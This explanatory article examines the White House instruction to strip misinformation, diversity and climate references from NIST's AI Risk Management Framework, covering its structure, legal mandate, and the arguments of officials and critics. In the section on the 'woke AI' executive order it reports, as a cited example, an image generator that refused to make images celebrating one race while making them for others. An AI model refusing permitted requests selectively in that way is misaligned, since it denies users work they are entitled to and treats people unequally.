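# The dispute over removing diversity, misinformation and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

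## The framework and the White House instruction to revise it

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in January 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion (DEI) from the framework. The instruction is a single bullet point in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration said the deletions would rid federal AI guidance of ideology, while critics called them political interference in a technical document. NIST has since posted a notice that it is revising the framework.

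NIST is not a regulator, and ignoring the AI RMF breaks no law. The framework has influence because companies want an agreed account of what careful work with AI looks like, and few bodies can supply one that both competitors and government agencies will accept. When it came out, Andrew Burt, a lawyer who co-founded the firm BNH.ai, told AIwire (2023) that it was "voluntary, not regulatory", but added, "I think it's going to set the standard." News From The States later quoted a witness at a House Oversight Committee hearing who credited NIST with "a lot of recommendations that we actually follow". These two remarks do not show how widely the framework is used, but they fit how lawyers treat it. The law firm Goodwin (2025), for example, calls it "a foundational policy and governance document in the AI space".

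### How NIST made the framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of that year's defense authorization bill. The provision, now in title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years to work with public and private organizations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and told the director to update it periodically. The framework had to set out common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, privacy, fairness and bias, and could not require anyone to use a particular technology product.

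The legal origin of the AI RMF is a statute that predates the Biden administration by almost three weeks. The first Trump administration also had some influence on the framework's contents. In *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, NIST traces principles in the framework to a December 2020 executive order on the federal government's use of AI.

NIST began with a Request for Information, a formal call for written answers to its questions. It then held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The first draft came out in March 2022 and the second on August 18, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, dates the release to January 26, 2023, a few weeks past the two years Congress had allowed. NIST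 says the work took 18 months and drew on more than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government.

### How the framework works

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is 42 pages long and starts by defining risk as a composite of the probability that an event will occur and the magnitude of its consequences. A hospital program that misspells a patient's name every day may therefore pose less risk than one that recommends a fatal dose once in ten years. NIST gives no formula for combining the two quantities. It considers harm to individuals, organizations, society, the environment and the planet.

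NIST also does not tell an organization how much risk to accept. This limit, which NIST calls risk tolerance, is up to the organization, subject to applicable laws and industry rules. NIST's one firm recommendation is that an organization safely stop building and using any system that is already doing severe harm, or could cause a catastrophe, until the risks are under control.

Next comes an account of what makes an AI system trustworthy. NIST names seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is:

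- valid and reliable: it does its intended job, and keeps doing it
- safe: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it can withstand attacks and unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what that output means
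- privacy-enhanced: it limits intrusion and leaves people some control over their data
- fair, with harmful bias managed: the organization looks for discrimination in the system and works to reduce it

Validity and reliability are the base, because a system that fails at its job isn't trustworthy even if it is private or well explained. Harmful bias, in the last item, means systematic error or unequal treatment that can hurt people. The term refers to what a system does, not to who works at the company that built it.

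These characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which affects decisions about fairness. In such cases, NIST asks organizations to resolve the conflict openly and be able to justify the result, but it does not rank one characteristic above another.

The second half of the document explains how to put this into practice. Its main part, the Core, has four functions, which NIST divides into numbered categories and subcategories.

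| Function | What the organization does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture of risk management | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system, including for the seven characteristics | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them and plans for incidents | 4 | 13 |

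Each of the 72 subcategories describes an outcome, usually in one sentence. Most users would put the Govern outcomes in place first and then move to Map, which should give them enough information to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead with a system. But NIST says the Core is not a checklist, and organizations may choose the parts that suit them.

GOVERN 1.6, a subcategory that is not in dispute, shows how an organization might put part of the framework into practice. Its stated outcome is that "mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", with resources that match the organization's risk priorities. NIST leaves the method open. Suppose a hospital group adopts this subcategory. Someone in compliance asks each department and the purchasing office what AI they run, and keeps a list. The list might include a program that predicts sepsis, a website chatbot and a scheduling tool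 that a vendor switched on in a software update almost unnoticed. For each system, the group records the purpose, the supplier and a responsible person. Because the group allocates effort by risk, the sepsis program gets a detailed record and frequent review, while the scheduling tool might get a single row in a spreadsheet.

Other subcategories depend on this inventory. The hospital can document the setting in which doctors use the sepsis program (MAP 1.1), monitor its behavior in service (MEASURE 2.4) and retire it safely (GOVERN 1.7) only if management knows it has the program. If NIST deleted GOVERN 1.6, the hospital could keep its inventory, and no legal duty would disappear. But compliance staff would lose the prompt that led them to start the inventory and a federal text they could cite to justify its cost. The same is true of the subcategories that the three deletions might affect,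 including one on workforce diversity and one on environmental impact.

### The instruction

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He gave a group of senior officials 180 days to submit an action plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that goal.

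That review covers only actions "taken pursuant to" Biden's order, so it could not include the AI RMF, which NIST had published nine months before Biden signed the order. Changing the framework required a separate instruction, which came in the action plan.

The White House invited public suggestions for the plan and received more than 10,000 comments, according to *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, which the R Street Institute, a think tank, published the day the plan was released. Three officials signed the final plan, dated July 23, 2025: Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology; David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security advisor.

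The instruction to revise the AI RMF appears in the first of the plan's three pillars, "Accelerate AI Innovation", in a section titled "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". The White House directs the Commerce Department, through NIST, to lead a revision of the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". A footnote cites one document, AI RMF 1.0.

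The section has two other items. One would limit federal contracts for large language models to developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias", an idea Trump also took up in an executive order on "woke AI". The other has NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. In the paragraph before the three items, the White House argues that government policy must not interfere with free expression, and that the AI agencies buy should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". This general reason for the whole section does not explain why the framework had to drop diversity, misinformation and climate change in particular, or how a voluntary guide to risk management was restricting anyone's speech.

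The item's legal standing is less clear than its wording. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio placed it under "Recommended Policy Actions", a heading they used throughout the plan, and they describe the plan's contents as policy recommendations in their introduction. Outside readers have disagreed about its legal force. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), told its clients that the plan sets "nonbinding policy goals", while Goodwin told its clients that the plan "orders" the Commerce Department to make the revision. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels the plan "enacted" in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), though Congress never voted on it.

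On its page of mandates, NIST describes its part in the plan as a large number of "recommended policy actions". At the top of the online edition of the AI RMF, however, it says the plan "tasked" it with several actions, including the three deletions.

"Nonbinding" seems the better legal description of the plan, which is neither a statute nor an executive order, and it is hard to see who could sue to enforce it. In practice, the difference is small. NIST belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president, and Rubio said in the White House (2025) announcement that the plan's goals "set expectations for the Federal Government". A NIST director who received such a recommendation would have little room to decline it.

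The plan cannot, however, change the 2020 Act. Congress still requires NIST to maintain a framework, to work on it with outside organizations and to define the aspects of trustworthiness listed in the Act. None of the three subjects is on that list, so NIST can probably remove the words without breaking the statute. Its legal position would be weaker if it also removed the treatment of fairness or bias.

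### What the item leaves open

The item is very short and sets no deadline, although the plan is specific about timing elsewhere, calling for CAISI to host meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year. It also doesn't say how NIST should make the revisions. NIST could repeat the public request, workshops and drafts that produced version 1.0, or it could have a few employees search the document for the relevant passages and edit them. Either way, it would be subject to the Act's requirement of collaboration and its own promises about updates.

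The instruction also gives no replacement wording. If a sentence recommends a team with a diversity of backgrounds and expertise, NIST might cut it or keep only the advice about expertise. The size of the revision depends on what counts as a "reference". NIST could look only for the named terms and close synonyms, or it could also include related passages, such as those on the environmental impact of computing, which would make the revision much larger.

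The item also does not mention the documents NIST has published around the AI RMF, including the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile. The Playbook is an online companion that suggests actions for achieving the outcomes in the Core. The Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The footnote cites neither, so on a literal reading both could stay as they are. The Playbook would then still include advice on any subcategory that NIST had deleted from the Core. The review under Executive Order 14179 could cover the Generative AI Profile even if the item in the AI Action Plan does not, because Biden's order had directed NIST to write guidelines on generative AI.

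## What the framework says about diversity, misinformation and climate

Of the three subjects the White House wants removed, AI RMF 1.0 names only DEI. It uses the phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" twice and never uses the words "misinformation" or "climate". NIST's companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile, mentions misinformation repeatedly but never uses the full DEI phrase.

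| Term | Uses in AI RMF 1.0 | Uses in the Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0 | 5 |
| Disinformation | 0 | 8 |
| Diversity, equity, inclusion (as a phrase) | 2 | 0 |
| Climate | 0 | 0 |
| Carbon | 0 | 5 |
| Planet | 8 | 2 |

These counts leave out reference lists and any words inside diagrams. They also settle only a literal reading of the instruction.

### Misinformation

The AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation, disinformation or climate change. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University pointed out the first two omissions in a parenthetical remark in its summary of the AI Action Plan, the week the plan came out.

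NIST also does not discuss propaganda, deepfakes or content moderation in version 1.0. The closest it comes is the requirement that a system be accurate, which it defines, following an international standard, as closeness to the true values. This concerns whether a hospital's sepsis program is right about a patient, for example, and has nothing to do with what people may say online. In its discussion of security, NIST also mentions "abuse or misuse" of a model, which could include using AI to write propaganda but could equally mean fraud or hacking.

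So NIST could carry out this part of the instruction without changing any text. The officials who drafted the instruction may have had the Generative AI Profile in mind, but their footnote cites only version 1.0.

### Diversity, equity and inclusion

The more prominent of the two DEI references is the title of GOVERN 3, one of the six categories in the Govern function. In it, NIST asks organizations to prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. The other is in an appendix on who might help design an AI system, where NIST lists experts in DEI and accessibility as one of 14 kinds of participant, along with others such as data engineers and product managers.

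GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, has two subcategories. GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, with "diversity of demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds" as examples. GOVERN 3.2 covers policies on who does what when people work with AI systems, and who oversees those systems. It is not obvious why NIST put it under workforce diversity.

The words "diverse" and "diversity" appear 16 times in the framework. Some of these uses have little to do with DEI, such as NIST's reference to the "diverse set of actors" who handle a system over its life. Besides GOVERN 3.1, four passages mention demographic diversity among the people who work on AI. One is MAP 1.2, under which the people who work out a system's context should be demographically diverse and have broad expertise. If NIST rewrote only GOVERN 3, much the same recommendation would remain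 in MAP 1.2.

NIST wants diverse teams because, it argues, they share ideas and assumptions about a technology more openly, which helps them spot problems. It makes this argument twice in nearly the same words and cites no study either time.

Related words also appear in the framework's *Executive Summary*, where NIST writes that responsible AI should be "equitable", warns of "inequitable" outcomes and hopes for "inclusive economic growth". The last is a common phrase in economic policy and has nothing to do with whom a company hires. All three are still online, directly below the notice that a revision is in progress.

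### How harmful bias differs from DEI

GOVERN 3 is about the people who make decisions about an AI system. NIST covers harmful bias in how the system treats everyone else mainly in section 3.7, which explains fairness, and in MEASURE 2.11, where it asks organizations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative data. Human-cognitive bias arises in how people interpret a system's output. Systemic bias can exist in datasets, in an organization's practices and in "the broader society that uses AI systems". NIST says all three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

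Suppose a developer trained the sepsis program mostly on older patients' records, and it misses early signs of infection in younger patients. Under MEASURE 2.11, the hospital would compare the rate of missed cases across age groups and record the results. It could do this without a diverse team, and having one would not guarantee that the comparison was made.

The two subjects overlap, since a mixed team might notice bias, among other problems, and NIST uses some of the same vocabulary for both. At the start of section 3.7, NIST explains that fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity". If NIST deleted "and equity", the passage would still cover discrimination, and the hospital's test would stay the same. The discussion of systemic bias is harder to separate from the political dispute because it covers organizations and society as well as software. But deleting all of section 3.7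 would remove the explanation of one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

### Three ways to edit GOVERN 3

The effect of the instruction on GOVERN 3 depends on how NIST edits it. The versions below are illustrations, not NIST drafts.

| Edit | GOVERN 3 (title) | GOVERN 3.1 (diverse team) | GOVERN 3.2 (human roles and oversight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal deletion | Gives priority to "workforce accessibility processes" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
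| Rewording | Calls for mixed expertise in risk decisions | Asks for a range of disciplines, experience and expertise | Unchanged |
| Removal of the category | Gone | Gone | Gone, unless NIST moves it |

A literal deletion would remove "diversity, equity, inclusion" from the title and leave the rest. The new title would concern accessibility, such as whether a blind analyst can use the hospital's risk software, and would no longer fit the subcategories under it. But little would change for the hospital, because GOVERN 3.1 would still recommend a demographically diverse team, which is probably not what the White House intended.

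The rewording would keep the advice to bring a nurse, a statistician and a lawyer into decisions about the sepsis program, but drop the suggestion that the team's demographic makeup matters. How much the hospital would lose depends on whether that suggestion is right. An experienced night nurse might catch a flaw in the program whatever her demographic background. But a team in which nobody speaks the patients' first language might never think to test the program's instructions in that language. NIST would also have to decide what to do with "backgrounds", which can refer to careers or to ethnicity.

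If NIST removed the category, the hospital would lose the most, including advice that has nothing to do with DEI. GOVERN 3.2 prompts it to put in writing who may override a sepsis alert and who checks how doctors use the program. Under another subcategory, MAP 3.5, oversight processes should follow "organizational policies from the GOVERN function", and the main source of those policies would be gone. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST also attaches five suggested actions to GOVERN 3.2, including an acceptable-use policy for chatbots. NIST could avoid these problems by moving GOVERN 3.2 to GOVERN 2, which already covers roles and accountability.

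### Climate change and the environment

NIST never mentions climate, carbon or greenhouse gases in AI RMF 1.0, so a literal deletion of climate change would remove none of the framework's environmental text. That text is short and scattered. In the most direct passage, MEASURE 2.12, NIST asks organizations to assess and document the "environmental impact and sustainability" of training and managing AI models. NIST also brings up the environmental harm from heavy computing twice, though not quite consistently. It describes this harm in the body of the framework as a risk that AI shares with other software, but in an appendix as one of the risks that are new or greater with AI.

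Most of the eight uses of "planet" are in lists of what AI might harm or benefit. Two are in the description of a diagram, adapted from one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with "People & Planet" at its center. "Sustainability" appears four times, once in reference to an organization's own health.

Environmental impact is also a wider subject than climate change. A data center that drains a dry county's water supply harms the environment even if its carbon emissions are low. NIST's definition of safety, again from an international standard, rules out systems that endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". That would cover a program that opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant, so it is hard to read the definition as a reference to climate change. The call to remove climate change is more likely aimed at MEASURE 2.12, because training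 a large model takes a lot of electricity.

NIST could cut MEASURE 2.12 fairly cleanly because no other subcategory relies on it, though companies would lose a prompt to track the energy and water their models consume. Keeping MEASURE 2.12 but removing the word "planet" from MAP 1.1 might be messier. MEASURE 2.12 refers to impacts "identified in the MAP function", and no other subcategory in that function mentions the planet, so NIST would be asking organizations to measure something it had never explicitly told them to look for.

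### The Generative AI Profile

The Generative AI Profile is a separate document that NIST wrote under Biden's Executive Order 14110. Trump's revocation of that order did not withdraw the profile, and NIST still lists it on its main page about the framework.

In the profile, NIST describes twelve risks, from help with making weapons to the copying of protected work, and suggests actions for managing them under the relevant subcategories of the Core. One is Information Integrity, which includes the danger that AI will make it easier to run "large-scale dis- and mis-information campaigns". NIST defines misinformation as false or misleading content that is produced or spread unintentionally, and disinformation as the deliberate kind. It cites the example of a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that went viral and briefly pushed down the stock market.

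The White House named only misinformation, so if NIST applied the instruction literally to the profile, it would delete references to honest mistakes and keep those to deliberate deception. Only three of the suggested actions contain the word "misinformation". In one, NIST advises organizations to check their systems' output for "potential misinformation". This comes closest to the administration's concern about speech, because someone has to decide what is false. Most of the several dozen actions filed under Information Integrity raise that problem less directly. Many are about provenance, meaning where content came from and who has altered it, and rely on tools such as watermarks and digital signatures.

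Environmental Impacts is another of the twelve risks, and NIST goes further here than in version 1.0. It cites an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights from San Francisco to New York. The estimate comes from a 2019 paper, so it is a poor guide to current models, and NIST acknowledges that there is no agreed way to estimate generative AI's environmental impact. The suggested actions include measuring energy and water use and checking whether carbon offset programs work. NIST could keep all of this text under a ban on the word "climate", but would probably have to remove the carbon passages if the ban covered the subject.

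The profile has less material on workforce diversity to delete. NIST left out GOVERN 3.1, explaining that the profile covered only some of the subcategories. But it included MAP 1.2, with advice to form teams that reflect a range of skills, professions and demographic groups. The profile also recommends demographic diversity in red teams, which test a system by trying to make it fail.

Harmful bias gets much fuller treatment, as part of a risk called Harmful Bias and Homogenization. NIST reports that image generators, when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges, underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities. It does not specify whether the comparison is with the whole population or with the people who hold those jobs, which could change the result a good deal. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that the right baseline for a disparity between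 groups can be hard to establish.

For MEASURE 2.11, NIST suggests tests such as demographic parity, which compares how often a system gives each group a favorable result, and equalized odds, which compares error rates across groups. A company could run either test without a workforce diversity policy.

### What Congress requires on bias

Congress told NIST to address bias before either document existed. The 2020 Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 278h–1*, requires the framework to define fairness, bias and ethics. It also directs NIST to support standards and guidelines for testing AI training data and applications for bias. Another provision directed NIST to develop best practices for documenting datasets, including "what populations are included and excluded". NIST still lists bias testing among its mandates from Congress on a page it updated in March 2026.

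These provisions rule out the broadest reading of the White House's instruction. If NIST treated fairness and bias as forms of DEI and deleted everything on them, the framework would no longer define two terms that Congress requires it to define. The AI Action Plan gives NIST no authority to drop those definitions.

However, the Act makes it harder for NIST to drop the topic than to change the current text, because Congress did not define fairness or bias in this provision. NIST could probably shorten section 3.7 to a paragraph, or drop systemic bias and keep statistical bias, and still claim to have complied. MEASURE 2.11 may be easier to remove than the definitions. Congress asked for ways to assess trustworthiness only in general terms, so NIST could argue that other publications, such as the 2022 report on AI bias cited in section 3.7, fulfill its duty on bias testing.

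The U.S. Code provision protects GOVERN 3.1 and MEASURE 2.12 even less. It does not mention the makeup of teams or AI's environmental impact, and "ethics" is too vague to require either. It directs NIST to align the framework with international standards, which supplied the framework's definitions of safety and sustainability, but only "as appropriate".

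## The arguments for and against the deletions

The AI Action Plan gives no separate reason for each of the three deletions. The case for them comes from the plan's general argument around the recommendation, an executive order issued the same day, and later remarks by one of the plan's signers. Most critics attacked the executive order or the plan as a whole, and few discussed the AI RMF in detail.

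### The administration's case

In the AI Action Plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio argue that AI will shape how children learn, how adults work and what media people consume, so developers should build it "with freedom of speech and expression in mind", and government policy should not interfere. If a few systems come to supply much of what people read, a slant in those systems could affect a whole country.

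The officials don't explain how their argument applies to a guide on risk management. Presumably they think companies treat NIST's advice as the standard for responsible work and adjust their models to match. That is plausible for the Generative AI Profile, in which NIST advises companies to check output for misinformation, but less plausible for version 1.0, which never mentions misinformation.

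Kratsios gave a more specific defense in testimony to a House Science subcommittee on January 14, 2026. "We want NIST to be focused on advanced scientific metrology," he said, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Metrology is the science of measurement. He added that inserting "political rhetoric" into NIST's work "devalues and corrupts" what the agency does in other scientific fields. On this view, the 2023 text was already political, and the deletions would make it technical again.

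The best evidence for Kratsios's position is GOVERN 3.1, in which NIST recommends demographically diverse teams. NIST cited no study for the empirical claim that such teams find more flaws in AI systems, and a measurement agency that makes such claims without citing research can be accused of taking sides.

But metrology is an odd test for the item as a whole. Much of the Core has nothing to do with measurement, including the uncontroversial advice to decide who is responsible for a system. MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, does involve measurement. Engineers can meter the electricity and water a data center uses, and metrologists work on problems like the lack of an agreed way to estimate generative AI's environmental impact. Kratsios's argument supports rewriting GOVERN 3.1 much better than it supports removing the environmental material.

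The White House has another reason for the climate deletion. In the plan's introduction, officials reject "radical climate dogma" and call on the country to "Build, Baby, Build!", as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025). That argument is about permits and power plants. A voluntary suggestion that companies record their energy use does not stop anyone from building a data center, although officials may fear that opponents could later use the records.

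### The order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), contains the administration's fullest account of its objections to DEI in AI. Trump signed the order the day the plan came out, and it does not mention NIST or the AI RMF. In it, he describes DEI in AI as including "the suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output, discrimination by race or sex, and the use of concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". This description is in the order's statement of purpose, not its definitions, so its legal weight is uncertain.

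Trump gives three examples, without naming the models:

- One image generator, asked to picture the Pope, Vikings or the Founding Fathers, gave them a different race or sex.
- Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for people of other races.
- A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if that was the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

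The first example resembles a well-known failure of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 depicted the Founding Fathers and Nazi officials as Black. Trump blames training that put "DEI requirements" ahead of accuracy, but he does not say where those requirements came from, and nothing in the order connects them to NIST. A company that followed the AI RMF would have had reason to catch the first two failures. An image generator that gets historical figures wrong fails the first of NIST's seven characteristics, that a system be valid and reliable. One that refuses a request only for one race treats people unequally, which companies should look for under MEASURE 2.11.

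The order applies only to the large language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies must choose models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" requires it not to slant its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Trump told the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. Trump writes that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

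The order could still affect the AI RMF, because the item doesn't define "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and NIST has to decide what it means. Trump's description is mostly about what models produce. If NIST borrowed it, the deletion would apply less to GOVERN 3, which concerns the workforce, than to section 3.7, which discusses systemic and human-cognitive bias. NIST would then be cutting its explanation of harmful bias, the change most likely to conflict with the 2020 Act.

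### Support from outside the White House

Fortune (2025) reported that the tech industry's loudest Trump supporters had long rallied around the issue of liberal bias in chatbots, and linked the issue to the venture capitalists who endorsed him in 2024. Sacks, a former PayPal executive, had been criticizing "woke AI" for more than a year. These critics objected to products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but the public case for editing NIST's framework seems to have come mainly from officials.

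Supporters could also point to Britain, where a Labour government made a comparable choice. In February 2025 it turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute and said the body would no longer focus on bias or on the spread of disinformation through AI, according to Fortune (2025). So some people outside the American right also think a technical body can leave these subjects to others. However, changing an institute's future work is a milder step than editing guidance that companies already use.

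### The consortium agreement of March 2025

NIST had already made a similar change four months before the AI Action Plan. In 2023 it announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organizations to help it develop guidelines and measurement methods. Members sign a research agreement with NIST, and in early March 2025 the agency sent them a new version. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* describes the differences. The old agreement strongly encouraged technical work on discriminatory behavior in AI models, particularly in relation to gender, race, age and economic inequality. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the objectives in the new version.

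NIST also added an instruction for scientists to focus on "reducing ideological bias", according to an Associated Press article that the New York Sun ran as *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention to "Woke" AI*. The article also reported that the House Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other companies as part of an investigation into past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and to curb "harmful and biased outputs".

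The agreement is probably the best available guide to how NIST might interpret the deletions, because in it the agency chose which words to remove. The work NIST dropped concerned how models treat people, which is the subject of MEASURE 2.11, rather than whom companies employ. This weakens the case that NIST would cut the DEI language but keep the material on harmful bias.

More recent evidence is mixed. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and announced six task groups. One of them, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on problems that include "misinformation", leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. NIST was still using the word ten months after the White House asked it to remove it from the framework. But this task group's goal is to make language models dependable enough for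 intelligence analysts, and NIST does not mention fairness or discrimination in describing any of the six.

Consortium members may also find it harder to comment on such changes now. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, posted in July 2026, tells them to describe the consortium in public only with a paragraph from the agreement, and to submit op-ed drafts for clearance. These rules stop companies from implying that NIST endorses their products, but they also discourage criticism from people who know the work well.

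### What the critics were objecting to

Two commentaries from the weeks after the plan came out quote the NIST item and object to it. *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (Brookings, July 31, 2025) calls it "top-down censorship from the president" and a violation of the First Amendment. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Frances Mack writes that the administration equates DEI and climate change with misinformation, and that its argument about bias becomes "a disguised way to censor AI platforms".

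Neither objection fits the item very well. The First Amendment limits what the government can do to other people's speech, and the AI RMF is the government's own document. Brookings still applies the amendment by treating the rule on federal contracts as the means of enforcing the deletions, but the two items are separate, and a company could keep using the old framework without breaking the contract rule. The constitutional argument is stronger against the contract rule itself. Mack reads the item as calling DEI and climate change misinformation, but the White House lists all three as separate subjects to remove.

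Mack also quotes Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, who argues that AI is biased in every political direction because it lacks context. Kortz says AI "doesn't understand the difference" between the Founding Fathers, who were all white men, and doctors, who are not. If he is right, the same kind of testing would expose both the errors that offend conservatives and the ones that offend liberals.

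Other critics objected to different things. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, warned that the executive order would have "massive influence in the industry", in an Associated Press article republished by FIPA, a privacy group in British Columbia. Salvaggio (2025), a fellow at Tech Policy Press, criticized the demand that AI be ideologically objective. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained of a "witch hunt in academia", and Jason Corso of the University of Michigan compared the administration's approach to a Trojan horse. Biometric Update quotes both men in its article on the consortium agreement, but LeCun was discussing wider policy and Corso the dismantling of federal responsibility and funding for AI.

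Neither of the two senior Democrats mentioned the deletions in her opening statement at the January 2026 hearing (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2026), though the hearing gave Democrats an obvious chance to object. Kratsios was the only witness, and the Republican majority had listed the deletions in its briefing paper, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (House Science Committee, 2026). One purpose of the hearing was to prepare for renewing the 2020 Act, the law behind the framework. Haley Stevens of Michigan talked about the administration's proposal to cut NIST's budget by $325 million and eliminate 500 jobs in its laboratory program. Zoe Lofgren of California attacked Trump's order against state AI laws and the government's stake in Intel, and said the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI". Roll Call's article includes no Democratic reply to Kratsios's defense of the deletions.

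Stevens's complaint bears indirectly on that defense. If the White House wants NIST to concentrate on measurement, it is strange to propose cutting the laboratories that do it. When Kratsios testified, Congress seemed likely to reject the cut.

### Political interference

Critics say the White House is politicizing a technical document, and Kratsios says the document was already political. Gross (2025) reported in *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation* that legislators from both parties praised the framework at congressional hearings in June 2025, a month before the plan. The Republicans among them probably did not see the framework as propaganda, though their praise does not show that they endorsed every line. Thomas Leithauser, a legal analyst at Wolters Kluwer, told Gross that Congress likes NIST "because NIST doesn't issue regulations", and legislators could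 hold that view without knowing what GOVERN 3 says.

Whitford (2025) notes in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that NIST has long guarded its apolitical reputation, but that political tensions there were not new in 2025. Elected officials are also entitled to direct the agencies they run.

The critics have a better argument about procedure. NIST wrote version 1.0 in public. If it had reviewed the research on diverse teams, found it weak and proposed new wording for comment, few people could have called that interference. Instead, three White House officials announced the result, with no published evidence about any of the three subjects, and left NIST to carry it out.

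A later decision by the Commerce Department strengthens this argument. In January 2025, days before Trump returned to office, the department updated the scientific integrity policy for all its agencies, including NIST, to say that scientific findings must not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". On August 19, 2026, the department issued a revision without that language, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that the revision "eliminates the guardrails against political interference" in the department's data. The department did not respond to NPR's questions. *Science Agencies Pull 'Political Interference' Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation has made a similar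 change.

The experts NPR interviewed were worried about the census, and none of them mentioned NIST. The old policy was in force when the White House issued the AI Action Plan, and it did not prevent the instruction. It might not have applied, since advice on how to put together a team is not clearly a scientific finding. Still, a NIST employee who thinks an edit has no scientific basis can no longer cite the clearest passage on this in the department's own rules.

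NIST's center for testing AI models, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, has raised similar worries. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request concerns model testing rather than the framework, but it makes it harder to believe that NIST would revise the framework without political direction.

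### Risks that drop out of view

Another worry is that companies will stop measuring risks that NIST no longer names. Brookings points to documented cases of discrimination by AI systems in hiring, health care, housing and other fields, and asks whether the government would exclude developers as too "woke" for trying to fix such problems. Brookings is writing about federal contracts, but the concern also applies to the AI RMF, whose main use is to remind people what to check.

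The usual answer is that the framework is voluntary, so a company can still check whatever it likes. Large companies often do. Google, for example, publishes an annual environmental report, which Mack uses to show that the company's emissions rose between 2019 and 2024. But companies without a big sustainability department had more need of a prompt from NIST. Patrice Williams-Lindo, a management consultant, told Gross that NIST's guidance is often "the soft law before the hard law hits". If she is right, a subject removed from the framework may also be missing from later laws based on it.

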